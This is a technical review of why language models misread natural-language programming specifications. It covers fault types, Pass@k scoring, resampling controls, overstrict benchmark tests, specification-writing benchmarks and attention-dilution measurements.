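# Why language models misread natural-language programming specifications, and whether rewriting the specification helps

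## Specifications, misreadings and pass rates

Code generation is producing a computer program from a description of what the program must do. Today a person usually writes the description in ordinary language and a large language model writes the program. The specification is the description plus any examples and input limits that come with it. The intent is what the person wanted, which can include things they forgot to write down.

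When a model misreads a specification, the error is easy to overlook because the code is tidy and runs but solves a slightly different problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example from Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub. The prompt was a function with four inputs, x, y, z and w, and an instruction to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of the four numbers. Codex computed y + 3 and x − 4, but it did not subtract 4 from w, and it returned only the product of z and w.

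### How a description becomes a program

A language model writes code one token (a word, a symbol or a fragment of either) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the specification and what it has written so far, then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely token. At temperatures above zero, the same specification gives different programs on different runs.

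This procedure does not need a list of requirements to exist anywhere. Many models now write one before they start coding, but the code is not guaranteed to match it.

Tian and Chen (2026), in *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation*, divide code generation into four stages. In perception, the model interprets what the specification requires. In planning, it chooses an algorithm or breaks the task into steps. In implementation, it writes the code, and in repair, it corrects the code after feedback such as a failed test. They argue that most methods for improving generated code work on the last three stages, although a model may already "ignore or misperceive" parts of the specification in the first. They use the term "specification misalignment" for the difference between the specification as given and the one the model appears to have worked from.

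Three of these stages can leave something for researchers to examine: a plan, a program and a changed program. Perception leaves nothing, so researchers have to infer it from what comes afterwards. "The model misread the specification" is therefore always shorthand for something like "the program fits a different specification better than the one the model received".

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BeSpec*, instead separate the written intent, which is what the description literally states, from the true intent, which is what the task requires. Suppose a developer asks for a "copy" of an object that contains other objects, and wants the inner objects copied too. If the model writes code that copies only the outer object, the code doesn't contradict the text, but it misses the true intent. Judging code against either intent gives the same result when a specification is complete and clear,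 but many real specifications are neither.

### Four faults behind one failed test

Take a small specification: "return the distinct elements in descending order". For the input [3,1,3,2] the right output is [3,2,1].

A model may mistake the order and write a program that returns [1,2,3]. The text stated the order, so this is a misperception.

Now suppose the specification is only "return the unique elements". "Unique" can mean "with repeats removed", which keeps 1, 2 and 3, or "occurring exactly once", which keeps only 1 and 2. The text is ambiguous because both readings are reasonable and lead to different programs. It also gives no order. If the writer wanted descending order, the specification is missing a requirement, which is underspecification. A model can only guess at a missing requirement, so a wrong guess is not a misreading.

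Finally, the model may interpret the task correctly but write faulty code. For example, it writes its own loop to sort from largest to smallest but gets one comparison sign backwards. The output is again [1,2,3], this time because of an implementation error.

| Text of the specification | What the program does | Output for [3,1,3,2] | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the distinct elements in descending order" | removes repeats, sorts upwards because the order was mistaken | [1,2,3] | misperception |
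| "the unique elements in descending order" | keeps elements that occur once, sorts downwards | [2,1] | ambiguity |
| "the distinct elements" | removes repeats, sorts upwards for want of a stated order | [1,2,3] | underspecification |
| "the distinct elements in descending order" | removes repeats, means to sort downwards, has a reversed comparison | [1,2,3] | implementation error |

A test with expected output [3,2,1] fails in all four rows. Three of the rows have the same wrong output, so the output does not distinguish those three faults. Reading the code may not help either, since a model that misread the order and a model that made an error while writing the sort can produce the same program. A comment or written plan, if there is one, would help.

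Chen and colleagues collected training problems from open-source projects and noticed that some prompts underspecified the function, so a test could reject a valid solution. To filter these out, they had Codex write 100 programs per problem and dropped every problem on which all 100 failed. They described the dropped problems as "either ambiguous or too difficult", since the failures alone could not show which. Some tests also check details that the text never mentions, so a program based on a careful reading can still fail.

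### Rewrites that rearrange and rewrites that add

If the wording of a specification is at fault, the obvious remedy is to change it. There are two quite different ways to do so, and much of the argument over whether rewriting works depends on distinguishing between them.

An information-preserving rewrite reorders, structures or rewords what is already in the specification. For example, "Return the distinct elements in descending order" might become two numbered steps, "1. Remove repeats" and "2. Sort from largest to smallest". An information-adding rewrite supplies something new, such as a worked example, a rule for empty lists, or a hint about which algorithm to use.

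Rearranging a specification and adding information to it can fix different faults. Rearranging the text may help a model that overlooked part of it, but can't supply a sort order that nobody wrote down. Adding information can help with nearly any fault. It can even help when the model read the problem correctly but couldn't solve it, since a hint about the algorithm may be enough. So a higher pass rate after information is added doesn't show that the model had misread the original.

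It is harder to tell whether a rewrite adds information when the specification includes examples. Suppose the text is "return the unique elements" and the example shows [3,1,3,2] becoming [3,2,1]. The example fits both "distinct elements in descending order" and "most frequent first, with the larger number first in a tie". A rewrite that picks the first rule adds information, though it can look as if it only spells out the example. If a model picks the rule, that information is a guess about the intent.

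*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) reports what amounts to an early experiment in rewriting specifications by hand. The researchers paid crowdworkers to write short Python tasks, then found that some lacked detail or were ambiguous. One asked for a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle" without saying whether to include larger squares made up of smaller ones. The researchers edited and pruned the tasks. On 100 tasks that exist in both versions, their model's success rate was 63% with the original version and 79% with the edited one.

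The editors also replaced odd function signatures and made sure the tests matched the text, so the result combines the effects of clearer wording, added information and fairer tests. It shows that the quality of a task description and its tests can change the score a lot, but not how much of the 63% came from misreading.

### The benchmarks and their tests

Nearly all the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with tests. Six of them matter here.

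- **HumanEval** is a set of 164 short Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand, with 7.7 tests each on average.
- **MBPP** (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is the set of 974 crowdworker tasks from Austin and colleagues, with three tests each.
- **APPS** is a collection of 10,000 problems from programming websites, averaging 293 words each, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, assembled in three levels of difficulty.
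- **CodeContests** is Google DeepMind's set of contest problems, of which researchers usually use the 165 test problems.
- **xCodeEval** draws about 7,500 problems from the contest site Codeforces and covers many programming languages.
- **LiveCodeBench**, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, keeps adding new contest problems and records their release dates, so that researchers can test a model only on problems newer than its training data.

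Tian and Chen left out HumanEval and MBPP because models already solve more than 95% of their problems with plain prompting. The contest problems are harder and have longer texts, so models have more chances to misread them, but also more chances to fail in every other way.

There are three kinds of tests. Public tests are the examples that accompany the task, and a method may use them freely. Generated tests are written by a model. Private tests are hidden and used only for scoring. Every test needs an oracle, meaning a source for the expected output. For private tests, the oracle is usually the contest site or a reference solution. For generated tests, it is often the model itself, which is a weakness because a model that misreads "descending" as "ascending" may well write a test that expects [1,2,3], and the wrong program will then pass.

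Passing its tests doesn't prove a program correct either, particularly when there are few tests. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand a model's apparent solutions to 12 APPS problems with only two tests each, and found that eight were wrong.

### Pass@k and partial credit

The standard score is Pass@1, the share of problems for which the single submitted program passes every scoring test. It is a special case of Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes.

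One could measure Pass@k by drawing k programs per problem and checking whether any passes, but the result would swing a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and compute for each problem

Pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no correct one. Averaging over problems gives the score.

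Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 of them pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are C(10,5) = 252 possible groups of five programs, and C(7,5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so Pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler estimate 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 gives 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

Pass@1 counts only programs that pass every test. The average pass ratio gives partial credit by averaging the share of tests passed on each problem. Hendrycks and colleagues reported both measures, calling them "strict accuracy" and "test case average", because models in 2021 solved so few problems completely that strict accuracy alone could hide progress.

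Pass@1 and the average pass ratio can differ widely for the same programs. For example, a model might write one program for each of four problems, with ten tests per problem, and the programs might pass 10, 9, 9 and 0 tests. Pass@1 is then 25%, because only one program passes every test. The average pass ratio is (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0) / 4, which is 70%.

The two measures can diverge as sharply in real results. Xu and colleagues scored the same programs on 300 APPS problems twice, first with the original private tests and then with an extended set that adds more than 100 tests per problem. For programs that gpt-5-mini wrote from a plain prompt, Pass@1 fell from 72.3% to 29.3%, while the average pass ratio fell only from 78.0% to 64.0%. Many programs evidently failed just a few of the added tests. The scores are consistent with programs mishandling rare cases, but also with some added tests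 requiring behavior that is wrong or unstated.

The average pass ratio does not measure how nearly the model read the specification correctly. A program that sorts in ascending order when the specification asks for descending order still passes every test whose input is empty, has one element or repeats a single number. If four tests in ten are like that, the program scores 40% with the order exactly backwards.

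An improvement in pass rate can be reported in percentage points or as a relative gain, and papers often put the larger number in the abstract. A rise from 20% to 25%, for example, is a gain of 5 percentage points and a relative gain of 25%. The two figures differ most when the starting score is low. On CodeContests with the model DeepSeek-Coder, Tian and Chen's method reached a Pass@1 of 7.88%, and the best competing method reached 4.85%. The relative gain is 62%, but the absolute gain is 3 percentage points, or 13 of 165 problems solved instead of 8.

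### Many attempts behind one Pass@1

For a pipeline, meaning a system that calls the model several times before it answers, pass@1 usually scores one submission, which may follow many attempts. Tian and Chen's method runs for up to ten rounds and submits the program that did best on the public and generated tests. Xu and colleagues select one program from a pool of 20 candidates and can generate new candidates over up to three rounds. In the self-repair part of LiveCodeBench, Jain and colleagues score the program after the repair.

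*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) goes further and reports a "cumulative pass@1", which counts a problem as solved if any of up to five attempts passes. The same tests end the loop and determine the score. This metric is much closer to Pass@5 than to Pass@1.

Trying several times is legitimate, and a developer who has tests can do the same. But comparing such a pipeline with a single plain attempt is misleading, because extra attempts raise the score even if the pipeline does nothing else of value. In the example above, making five plain attempts and choosing perfectly among them raises the chance of success from 0.30 to about 0.92 without any change to the specification.

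A system's pass rate also depends on how it chooses among the programs it generates. Chen and colleagues gave a version of Codex extra training on standalone functions, and it solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one program per problem. When it generated 100 programs per problem, picking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability solved 44.5%, and picking one that passed the scoring tests solved 77.5%. On introductory APPS problems, Codex's Pass@1 rose from 4.14% to 22.78% when the researchers drew 1,000 programs and kept only those that passed the three public examples. *CodeT* (2022) used model-written tests to choose among 50 programs and gained 7.4 points on introductory APPS problems. A rewriting method has to beat gains of this size, which don't require changing the specification.

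The fair control is therefore plain resampling, which means drawing as many programs from the original specification as the pipeline draws in total, choosing among them with the same selection tests, and submitting one. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about self-repair, in which a model tries to fix its failed program using an error message. With GPT-4 on APPS, ten initial programs with one repair each had 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 plain draws, while two initial programs with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 plain draws.

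The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested small models on a version of MBPP with more tests, allowing up to eight retries. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.8% when it repaired its programs using test feedback, an apparent gain of 12.2 points. But it solved 74.9% when it was sent the original prompt again with no mention of the failure. Models that saw their own failed program tended to return nearly the same one. At 7 billion parameters, resending the prompt and repair were statistically tied.

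Repair compares better with resampling in Arimbur's results, which come from somewhat larger models. With five attempts on HumanEval, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better with resampling (79.9% against 76.8%), a 70-billion-parameter one did better with repair (93.3% against 90.9%), and Qwen3 32B tied. But repair ran at temperature zero and resampling at 0.8, so feedback wasn't the only difference. Verma and Arimbur also disagree about how much compute the two methods use, probably because Verma stopped both at the first success, while Arimbur's resampling drew all five programs every time.

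These experiments test code repair, not specification rewriting, but the same control applies to both. Resampling helps only if some of the draws are correct. If a model takes "unique" to mean "occurring once" on every draw, then c is zero and more draws will not help, but one clarifying sentence might. Xu and colleagues suspect that this happens in practice, with many candidate programs sharing one misinterpretation. Problems that are solved only after the specification is rewritten are therefore better evidence that rewriting corrects misreadings than a higher average pass rate is. Those rewrites still need checking, because they may have added a hint that solved a hard problem rather than made the text clearer.

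## What a failed test shows about the model's reading

When every program a model writes for a problem fails, the model may have misread the specification the same way each time, or the test may check something the specification never mentions. *SETA* (2026), a paper on building tasks for agents (systems in which a language model works in steps, running commands and editing files), gives an example of the second case. One task asked for a script that archives a set of project folders and writes a report in JSON, a common data format. The instruction described the report in prose but didn't give four exact names or values that the tests required. GPT-5.4 failed the same two tests in all five attempts because it chose other names and values. These repeated failures therefore aren't evidence that it misread the instruction.

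In a specification-oracle gap, the tests require a name, file path or message that the description never states. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden tests from hidden requirements. A JSON file the model has never seen is a fair test if the specification says that the program must read all valid JSON files. But if the specification asks for JSON and CSV and the tests also include YAML, YAML support is a hidden requirement.

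The gap resembles underspecification because the text lacks a detail that the program needs to pass, but the writer may not have wanted that detail at all. The pass rate doesn't distinguish the two cases. OpenAI separates them in its audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. "Overly strict tests" enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify, and so reject working programs. "Underspecified prompts" leave out a real requirement that a reader couldn't reasonably infer.

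### Finding tests that ask for too much

The problem is common in benchmarks built from real software projects. In SWE-bench and its successors, an agent receives a project's code and an issue (a bug report or feature request), then writes a patch, or change to the code. The hidden tests come from the change the project's developers originally made to resolve the issue. The developers wrote most of these tests to confirm that their own fix worked, so the tests may reject other fixes that also work.

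*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue is a request to stop a date-selection field from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the field to return exactly the string "0-0-0". A patch that instead returned the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

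Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, check each task for overspecified tests, which can reject reasonable correct fixes. Each model receives the specification and the tests, but not the original fix. It lists everything the tests require, including function calls, values, order and messages, and marks each requirement as settled by the text, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For each open requirement, it tries to describe a reasonable correct fix that would fail. It then scores the task from 1 to 4. A 3 means that the tests accept only one of several valid choices, and a 4 means that they check how the developer wrote the fix. A task counts as overspecified only if both models give it at least a 3.

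On 206 tasks with known answers, the pair flagged 100 of the 112 that human reviewers had found overspecified (89% recall) and 4 of the 94 known to be fine. Its precision was therefore 96%, but that figure is high partly because more than half of these tasks were overspecified. With the same error rates, precision would be about 87% on a benchmark where 23% of tasks are overspecified. The known cases were also clear ones, so accuracy on borderline tasks may be worse.

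One of the four false flags was for a test that required a list with its duplicates removed to be in a fixed order, although the text gave no order. Strictly, the flag was right, since another order would have been reasonable. Nearly all the leading agents passed anyway because they happened to choose the order the test expected, which shows that a hidden requirement can go unnoticed when agents guess it correctly.

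### How many failures are the tests' fault

The two models flagged 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators had already screened for unfair tests, and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. On Verified, the 30 best published submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others.

That difference alone doesn't prove that the tests are at fault, since hard tasks might be flagged more often. So Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests and regraded 2,186 patches from flagged tasks that had failed the issue's tests but broken nothing else. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests to drop only the requirements that the specification leaves open. The edited tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept both the developers' fix and the patches that had passed before. Under these tests, 61% of the failed patches passed.

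Loosening a test lets more patches pass even if the original was fair, so the researchers needed a control. They made the model loosen one requirement on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from only five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, which suggests that the original tests had correctly rejected them. When the model was allowed to decline the edit, it did so on every control task. That result is limited evidence because the editing model was also one of the two judges and was partly repeating its own verdict.

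The 61% is therefore an upper bound on the share of the patches that were correct. The rates above imply that a top submission failed about 127 of the 500 tasks on average, and a median of 45 would pass under the loosened tests. Up to about a third of the best agents' failures on this benchmark may therefore not be evidence of a misreading or any other mistake. Counting those tasks as solved would also change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, by up to ten places.

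Longer specifications don't remove the problem. Tasks in SWE-bench Pro include lists of requirements and interface details, yet Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged a larger share of them than of those in SWE-bench Verified.

How likely a benchmark is to test for unstated requirements depends largely on how it was built. Contest problems like those in APPS and CodeContests carry little risk of this, because the program only reads input and prints output in a format that the problem statement gives. Tests taken from a project's history call functions by name and compare messages word for word, and the task description may not give those names or messages. Builders can repair such tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) lists "unstated test requirement" among its categories of defect, and kept 642 of the original 731 tasks after repairs and removals.

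Supplying the missing name doesn't always fix the failure. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tested hints that gave agents only the names of selected functions and other program elements. Disclosing more names did not consistently raise the share of tasks solved, so an unstated name is often not the only obstacle. A mismatched name can also be the agent's mistake. *FeatureArc* (2026), which tests agents on features that change over several stages, counted 228 failures in which the agent's code prevented the hidden tests from compiling. Mismatches such as missing functions or wrong parameter types caused 61.4% of them.

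Anyone studying misreadings needs to check the test before attributing a failure to the model's reading. If the specification neither states nor implies the expected behavior, the failure should be counted separately from misreadings.

### Asking the model for its reading

Even a fair test checks only the program, not how the model interpreted the specification. One way to test the interpretation more directly is to ask the model to write what the specification means in a form that a computer can check.

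*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) asks models for two Python functions. The precondition checks whether an input is allowed. The postcondition checks whether an output is right for a given input, a check that usually doesn't require solving the problem. For "return the distinct elements in descending order", the precondition might check that the input is a list of numbers. The postcondition would check that the output contains every value in the input and no others, has no repeats, and runs from largest to smallest. A model that had mistaken the order would write a postcondition that rejects [3,2,1], so the misreading would be visible, with no sorting code to obscure it.

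The benchmark scores these functions as correct if they accept every valid example, and complete if they reject every invalid one. A postcondition that checks only for descending order and no repeats is correct but incomplete, because for the input [3,1,3,2] it also accepts [3] and the empty list. To pass, a model's answer must be both correct and complete.

The tasks are 2,494 self-contained problems from the programming site LeetCode and 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified. For the LeetCode problems, the site's judging system supplied the correct outputs and determined which inputs were allowed. The invalid outputs came from faulty programs that language models wrote, so they resemble mistakes models make.

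Of 15 models, GPT-5-mini did best on the LeetCode problems, passing 47.0%. Its answers were correct on 82.0% of the problems but complete on only 59.7%. Most models showed the same imbalance, accepting valid behavior but also much that was invalid. On the SWE-bench issues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 20.2%, and the imbalance was reversed. Its answers were complete on 57.2% of the issues and correct on 37.4%, so they more often rejected valid behavior.

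The same models solve far more problems than they can describe in this form. Qwen3-32B, without its reasoning mode, solved 71.2% of the LeetCode problems but passed only 13.1% when it had to write the conditions. Chen, Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can write good code without deeply understanding what the program should do.

The scores do not fully support that conclusion. A single missed input limit fails the whole answer, and wrong types and ranges account for about half of the errors on the LeetCode problems. If a problem guarantees numeric input and the model's precondition doesn't rule out text, the precondition is incomplete, but the model's program may still be correct because it will never receive text. Models can also make programming mistakes when writing the conditions. On the SWE-bench issues, the most common errors included failures to work out how the surrounding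 code fits together. Those issues come from Verified, so some of the "valid" behavior depends on details like Django's "0-0-0", which no reader could have put into a postcondition.

The conditions do carry some information about the task. The researchers had a model write ten programs per problem, then chose among them by running the model's own conditions on inputs it had also written. For Qwen3-32B, this raised Pass@1 from 71.2% to 73.9%. The gain of 2.7 points is small, but it came from the same model reading the same text, so some of its failures were not misreadings. In those cases, the model's conditions were good enough to reject its own faulty code.

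Newer agents still find this work hard. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tests how well agents turn a specification into automatic checks of whether a program obeys it. Four agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6, attempted 291 tasks, and none produced faithful checks for more than 63% of them. The false alarms came from checks that asserted more than the specification requires. An agent can therefore invent requirements as well as miss them, and its checks can then fail a program that follows the specification.

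### Tests with and without the rules

Coding agents usually write tests for their own work and revise until those tests pass. Whether this catches a misreading depends on where the expected answers come from. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) separates the effect of the number of tests from the effect of their source.

A model writes a small Python function from a short ticket that omits some of the rules for unusual inputs. A second model, always Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes tests without seeing the code. Sonnet 4.6 also repairs the code, using the tests that failed. Hand-written tests that no model sees then check the final version. The main comparison is between two kinds of test writer. One gets only the ticket and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases, while the other also gets a list of the rules and writes one test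 for each.

In the core experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three versions of a function for each of eight tasks. Of the 48 functions, 30 had a bug. These are the results for the variants after one round of repair. For two variants, the researchers measured only how many bugs the tests caught.

| What the test writer received | Buggy functions caught | Functions correct after repair |
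|---|---|---|
| Ticket only | 0 of 30 | 38% |
| Ticket only, twice as many tests | 3 of 30 | 42% |
| Ticket, with a plan of behaviors to test first | 2 of 30 | not measured |
| Ticket, with an instruction to test edge cases | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Ticket and the rules as a paragraph | 27 of 30 | not measured |
| Ticket and the rules as a list, one test per rule | 30 of 30 | 100% |

Doubling the number of tests made little difference, and neither did planning them. Nearly all of the rules' benefit came from their content, since a plain paragraph worked almost as well as a list. When Haeri and Ghelichi added Claude Opus 4.8 as a third coding model and allowed two rounds of repair with the edge-case tests, all three models ended up with 62% of functions correct using those tests and 100% using the rules. The larger model wrote better first drafts but still reached only 62% with the tests.

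The tests written without the rules sometimes made the code worse. In a task about formatting durations, the hidden rule was to omit units that are zero, so one hour should appear as "1h". A test written without that rule required "1h 0m 0s", and the repair step pushed the code toward that wrong answer. In a separate check on three trickier tasks, tests written without the rules rejected correct code 33% of the time, while tests written from the rules never did.

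The coding model was given only the ticket, which left rules out, so the fault was mainly underspecification, and the list of rules added information. These results therefore don't prove that a second look at the specification corrects misreadings. Some of the false alarms have a similar cause. One test writer assumed that a function for naming spreadsheet columns should raise an error when given column 0. The rule required only that the input be a positive integer, which left the behavior for 0 open, and the reference program returned an empty string.

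The experiment shows how little a model's own tests can reveal about requirements the model wasn't given. When the researchers removed the rules about invalid inputs from the list, detection of the core bugs fell from 30 of 30 to 6 of 30. Rules that a model derived from the ticket on its own recovered only part of the benefit, because they mostly restated the normal cases. On eight further tasks where the text was complete and the difficulty lay in the algorithm, the models made no errors in 45 valid attempts, so there were no bugs for the tests to find.

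The main set has only 18 short tasks, and the researchers wrote the tickets, the rules and the scoring tests. But they also repeated the comparison on functions from existing libraries and used each library's own behavior as the standard. On code from Hugging Face's transformers library and the language toolkit NLTK, tests written from the rules caught 90% of the bugs, and the edge-case tests caught 40%.

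### Where current agents stand

Agents in late 2026 make few mistakes on a single well-specified request. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on requests reconstructed from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. When the agents were given one request at a time, they completed 95% of them on average. When they had to complete 20 requests in a row, building on their own earlier code with no feedback, they completed 51% of the chains.

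The drop is less dramatic than it sounds because the first percentage is a share of requests and the second is a share of whole chains, each of which needs everything to work at the end. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of failing each request, it would get through 20 requests without a failure 36% of the time (0.95^20). The agents completed 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking a test. The 51% figure is higher because it is based only on the final code, and agents sometimes repaired earlier damage by accident.

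However, chaining made individual requests harder. Within the chains, the models completed between 66% and 84% of requests. After a mistake that nobody had pointed out, the next request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same request on the developers' code. When the agents built on earlier work of their own that had passed the hidden tests, they did nearly as well as on the developers' code, so their programming style does not explain the extra failures.

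A model that had seen the hidden tests wrote the benchmark's specifications, so the researchers had to guard against the specification-oracle gap, where tests require behavior that the text omits. They had two models attempt each request from the text alone, and the models solved 78% of the requests. The researchers checked the rest for such omissions, then either rewrote the text or kept the request as hard but fair. Models from three families also had to check the final wording against the tests and approve it. No human has reviewed the specifications yet, but a failure on this benchmark is better evidence that the agent made a mistake than a failure on SWE-bench is.

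Even so, most of these mistakes don't look like misreadings. A model sorted the failed requests by cause, and for nine of the ten agents the most common cause was breaking behavior the request hadn't touched. Wrong logic was a separate cause, and so was leaving part of the specification unimplemented, which is the closest match to misreading. These labels are only indicative, since no person checked them.

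The agents were also poor at judging finished code. Each model reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, and the verdicts were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The four Claude models, both GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. A reviewer that accepts wrong code may have misread the specification in the same way as the code's author, or may have read it correctly and overlooked the bug.

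An agent's own tests are only a little more informative. In *FeatureArc*, 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's tests passing also passed the hidden tests. Of the stages where the agent's tests targeted every stated criterion, 45% still failed the hidden tests.

External feedback helped more, even when it contained almost no information. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed one repair. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The agent had to find each mistake using the specification and code it already had, so it could fix some of these failures without a better specification. If a rewriting method also includes feedback that the model has failed, the method's measured improvement would include these repairs.

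## Overlooked words: attention measurements and moved sentences

When a program leaves out something the specification plainly states, an obvious explanation is that the model gave those words too little attention. Language models have a mechanism called "attention", which researchers can measure to test this explanation.

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, the model updates its representation of every token by mixing in information from earlier tokens. Attention weights set how much information comes from each token. They add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate weights and can pick up different relationships between words.

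Suppose a model is writing a program for "return the distinct elements in descending order" and has reached the sort. If the attention weights on "descending" are tiny at this step, little information from that word reaches the choice of the next token, and the model may write the more common ascending sort. If this hypothesis is right, making that word more prominent should correct the misreading without adding any new information to the specification.

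### Comparing models with programmers

For *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2024), Kou, Chen and colleagues had two programmers mark the essential words in all 1,138 tasks of HumanEval and MBPP. The programmers marked an average of seven words per description, out of about 30. Nearly half of the marked words were properties, such as "first" or "all". The researchers then estimated which words mattered most to each of six models, including GPT-4 and five much smaller ones.

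There is no agreed way to measure how much attention a model pays to each word. CodeGen-2.7B, the best of the small models, has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, so it produces 1,024 sets of attention weights for every token it writes. Kou and colleagues tried 12 methods. Six added up attention weights, and four used gradients, which measure how much a slight change to each input token would affect the output. The other two altered the description and compared the resulting programs. One of these, BERT masking, replaces a word with a plausible substitute and has the model write the program again. The word gets a high score if the new program differs a lot from the old one.

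BERT masking doesn't use attention weights, so it also works on GPT-4, whose weights are secret. It measures a word's influence on the program, which is more relevant to the hypothesis. Its scores generally matched the programmers' choices better than the attention weights did, perhaps because other parts of a transformer also affect the output.

Even so, agreement was poor with this method, below 0.3 for every model on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But agreeing with programmers doesn't seem to make a model better at coding. GPT-4 solved 67% of the tasks, yet its five highest-scoring words had an agreement of only 0.04 with the programmers' choices, the lowest of the six models. The highest agreement in the study, 0.48, came from the last-layer attention weights of CodeParrot, which solved less than 4% of the tasks.

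Kou and colleagues examined 211 wrong programs, 172 from CodeGen and 39 from GPT-4, to see whether neglected words explain errors. They found an explanation in the word scores for 57 of the programs.

| Pattern in the word scores | Wrong programs | Example from CodeGen |
|---|---|---|
| Low score for a condition | 6 | For "a" followed by "zero or more" b's, the code requires at least one b |
| Low score for a descriptive word | 13 | Asked for a power of the "individual elements" of a list, the code computes it for one element |
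| Low score for an operation | 6 | Asked to "count" matching pairs in two lists, the code checks whether the lists are equal |
| Low score for a data type or value | 7 | Asked for words with a "z" inside, the code never looks for a z |
| High score, wrong meaning | 25 | Asked for the nth "bell number", the code computes a factorial |

The largest group doesn't fit the hypothesis. For example, CodeGen's program for the nth Bell number, which is the number of ways to divide n items into groups, returns 120 when n is 5. The correct answer is 52, and 120 is the factorial of 5. "Bell" was among the highest-scoring words in the description, so the model had not skipped it. The model evidently lacked a definition of the term. Giving the word more weight would not supply one, but adding the definition to the specification might.

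That leaves 32 of the 211 errors (15%) in which a low score matches the mistake. This figure may be too high, because the researchers looked for these patterns only in failed programs. CodeGen's ten highest-scoring tokens covered about 69% of what the programmers had marked, so a typical task would have about two marked words outside the top ten whether or not the program worked. A search for a neglected word to explain a failure therefore has a good chance of finding one. For GPT-4, all five patterns together explained only three of the 39 errors.

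### Why attention to the prompt falls

Tian and Zhang (2025), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, measured the share of last-layer attention that five coding models gave to the prompt rather than to the code written so far. The share fell as the code grew, and a gradient-based measure fell too. They call this attention dilution and suggest that it causes errors. In one of their examples, CodeLlama 7B had to count uppercase vowels and overlooked the word "uppercase".

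Some of this decline happens simply because the code gets longer. If a model gave every token equal weight, a prompt of P tokens would receive P / (P + t) of the attention after t tokens of code. A 100-token prompt would receive half of the attention after 100 tokens of code and a fifth after 400, even though each prompt token still had as much weight as any other token. *LaPA$^2$* (2025), a paper on controlling long generated texts, reports that the measured attention to a fixed opening passage closely fits a curve of this shape. *AggTruth* (2025), which uses attention to detect statements that a source passage doesn't support, corrects for the effect by also recording the passage's share of the total text.

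A model can still have access to a requirement when its share of attention falls. For example, once the model has written a line that defines the vowels as "AEIOU", it can get the information from that line when generating later tokens. High attention weights can also mislead, because some tokens, often the first in the text, receive a lot of weight but carry little information.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured the loss more directly. Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by the same text and tracked how far apart their internal states remained. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−0.55 to t^−0.7, where t is the length of the shared text, so each doubling of that text removed about a third of the difference. The prompt's effect on the model's internal state therefore fades, but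 the shared text consisted of unrelated encyclopedia passages, which could not preserve a requirement from the prompt as code can.

To support their claim that dilution causes errors, Tian and Zhang compare program lengths. On LiveCodeBench, failed programs were on average 42% longer than passing ones for easy problems, 40% longer for medium ones and 96% longer for hard ones. Comparing within difficulty levels only partly controls for difficulty, because each level covers a wide range and harder problems tend to need longer programs. A model with no good approach to a problem may also write long, roundabout code, so the extra length may be a result of the model's trouble rather than its cause. It would be better to compare passing and failing programs for the same problem.

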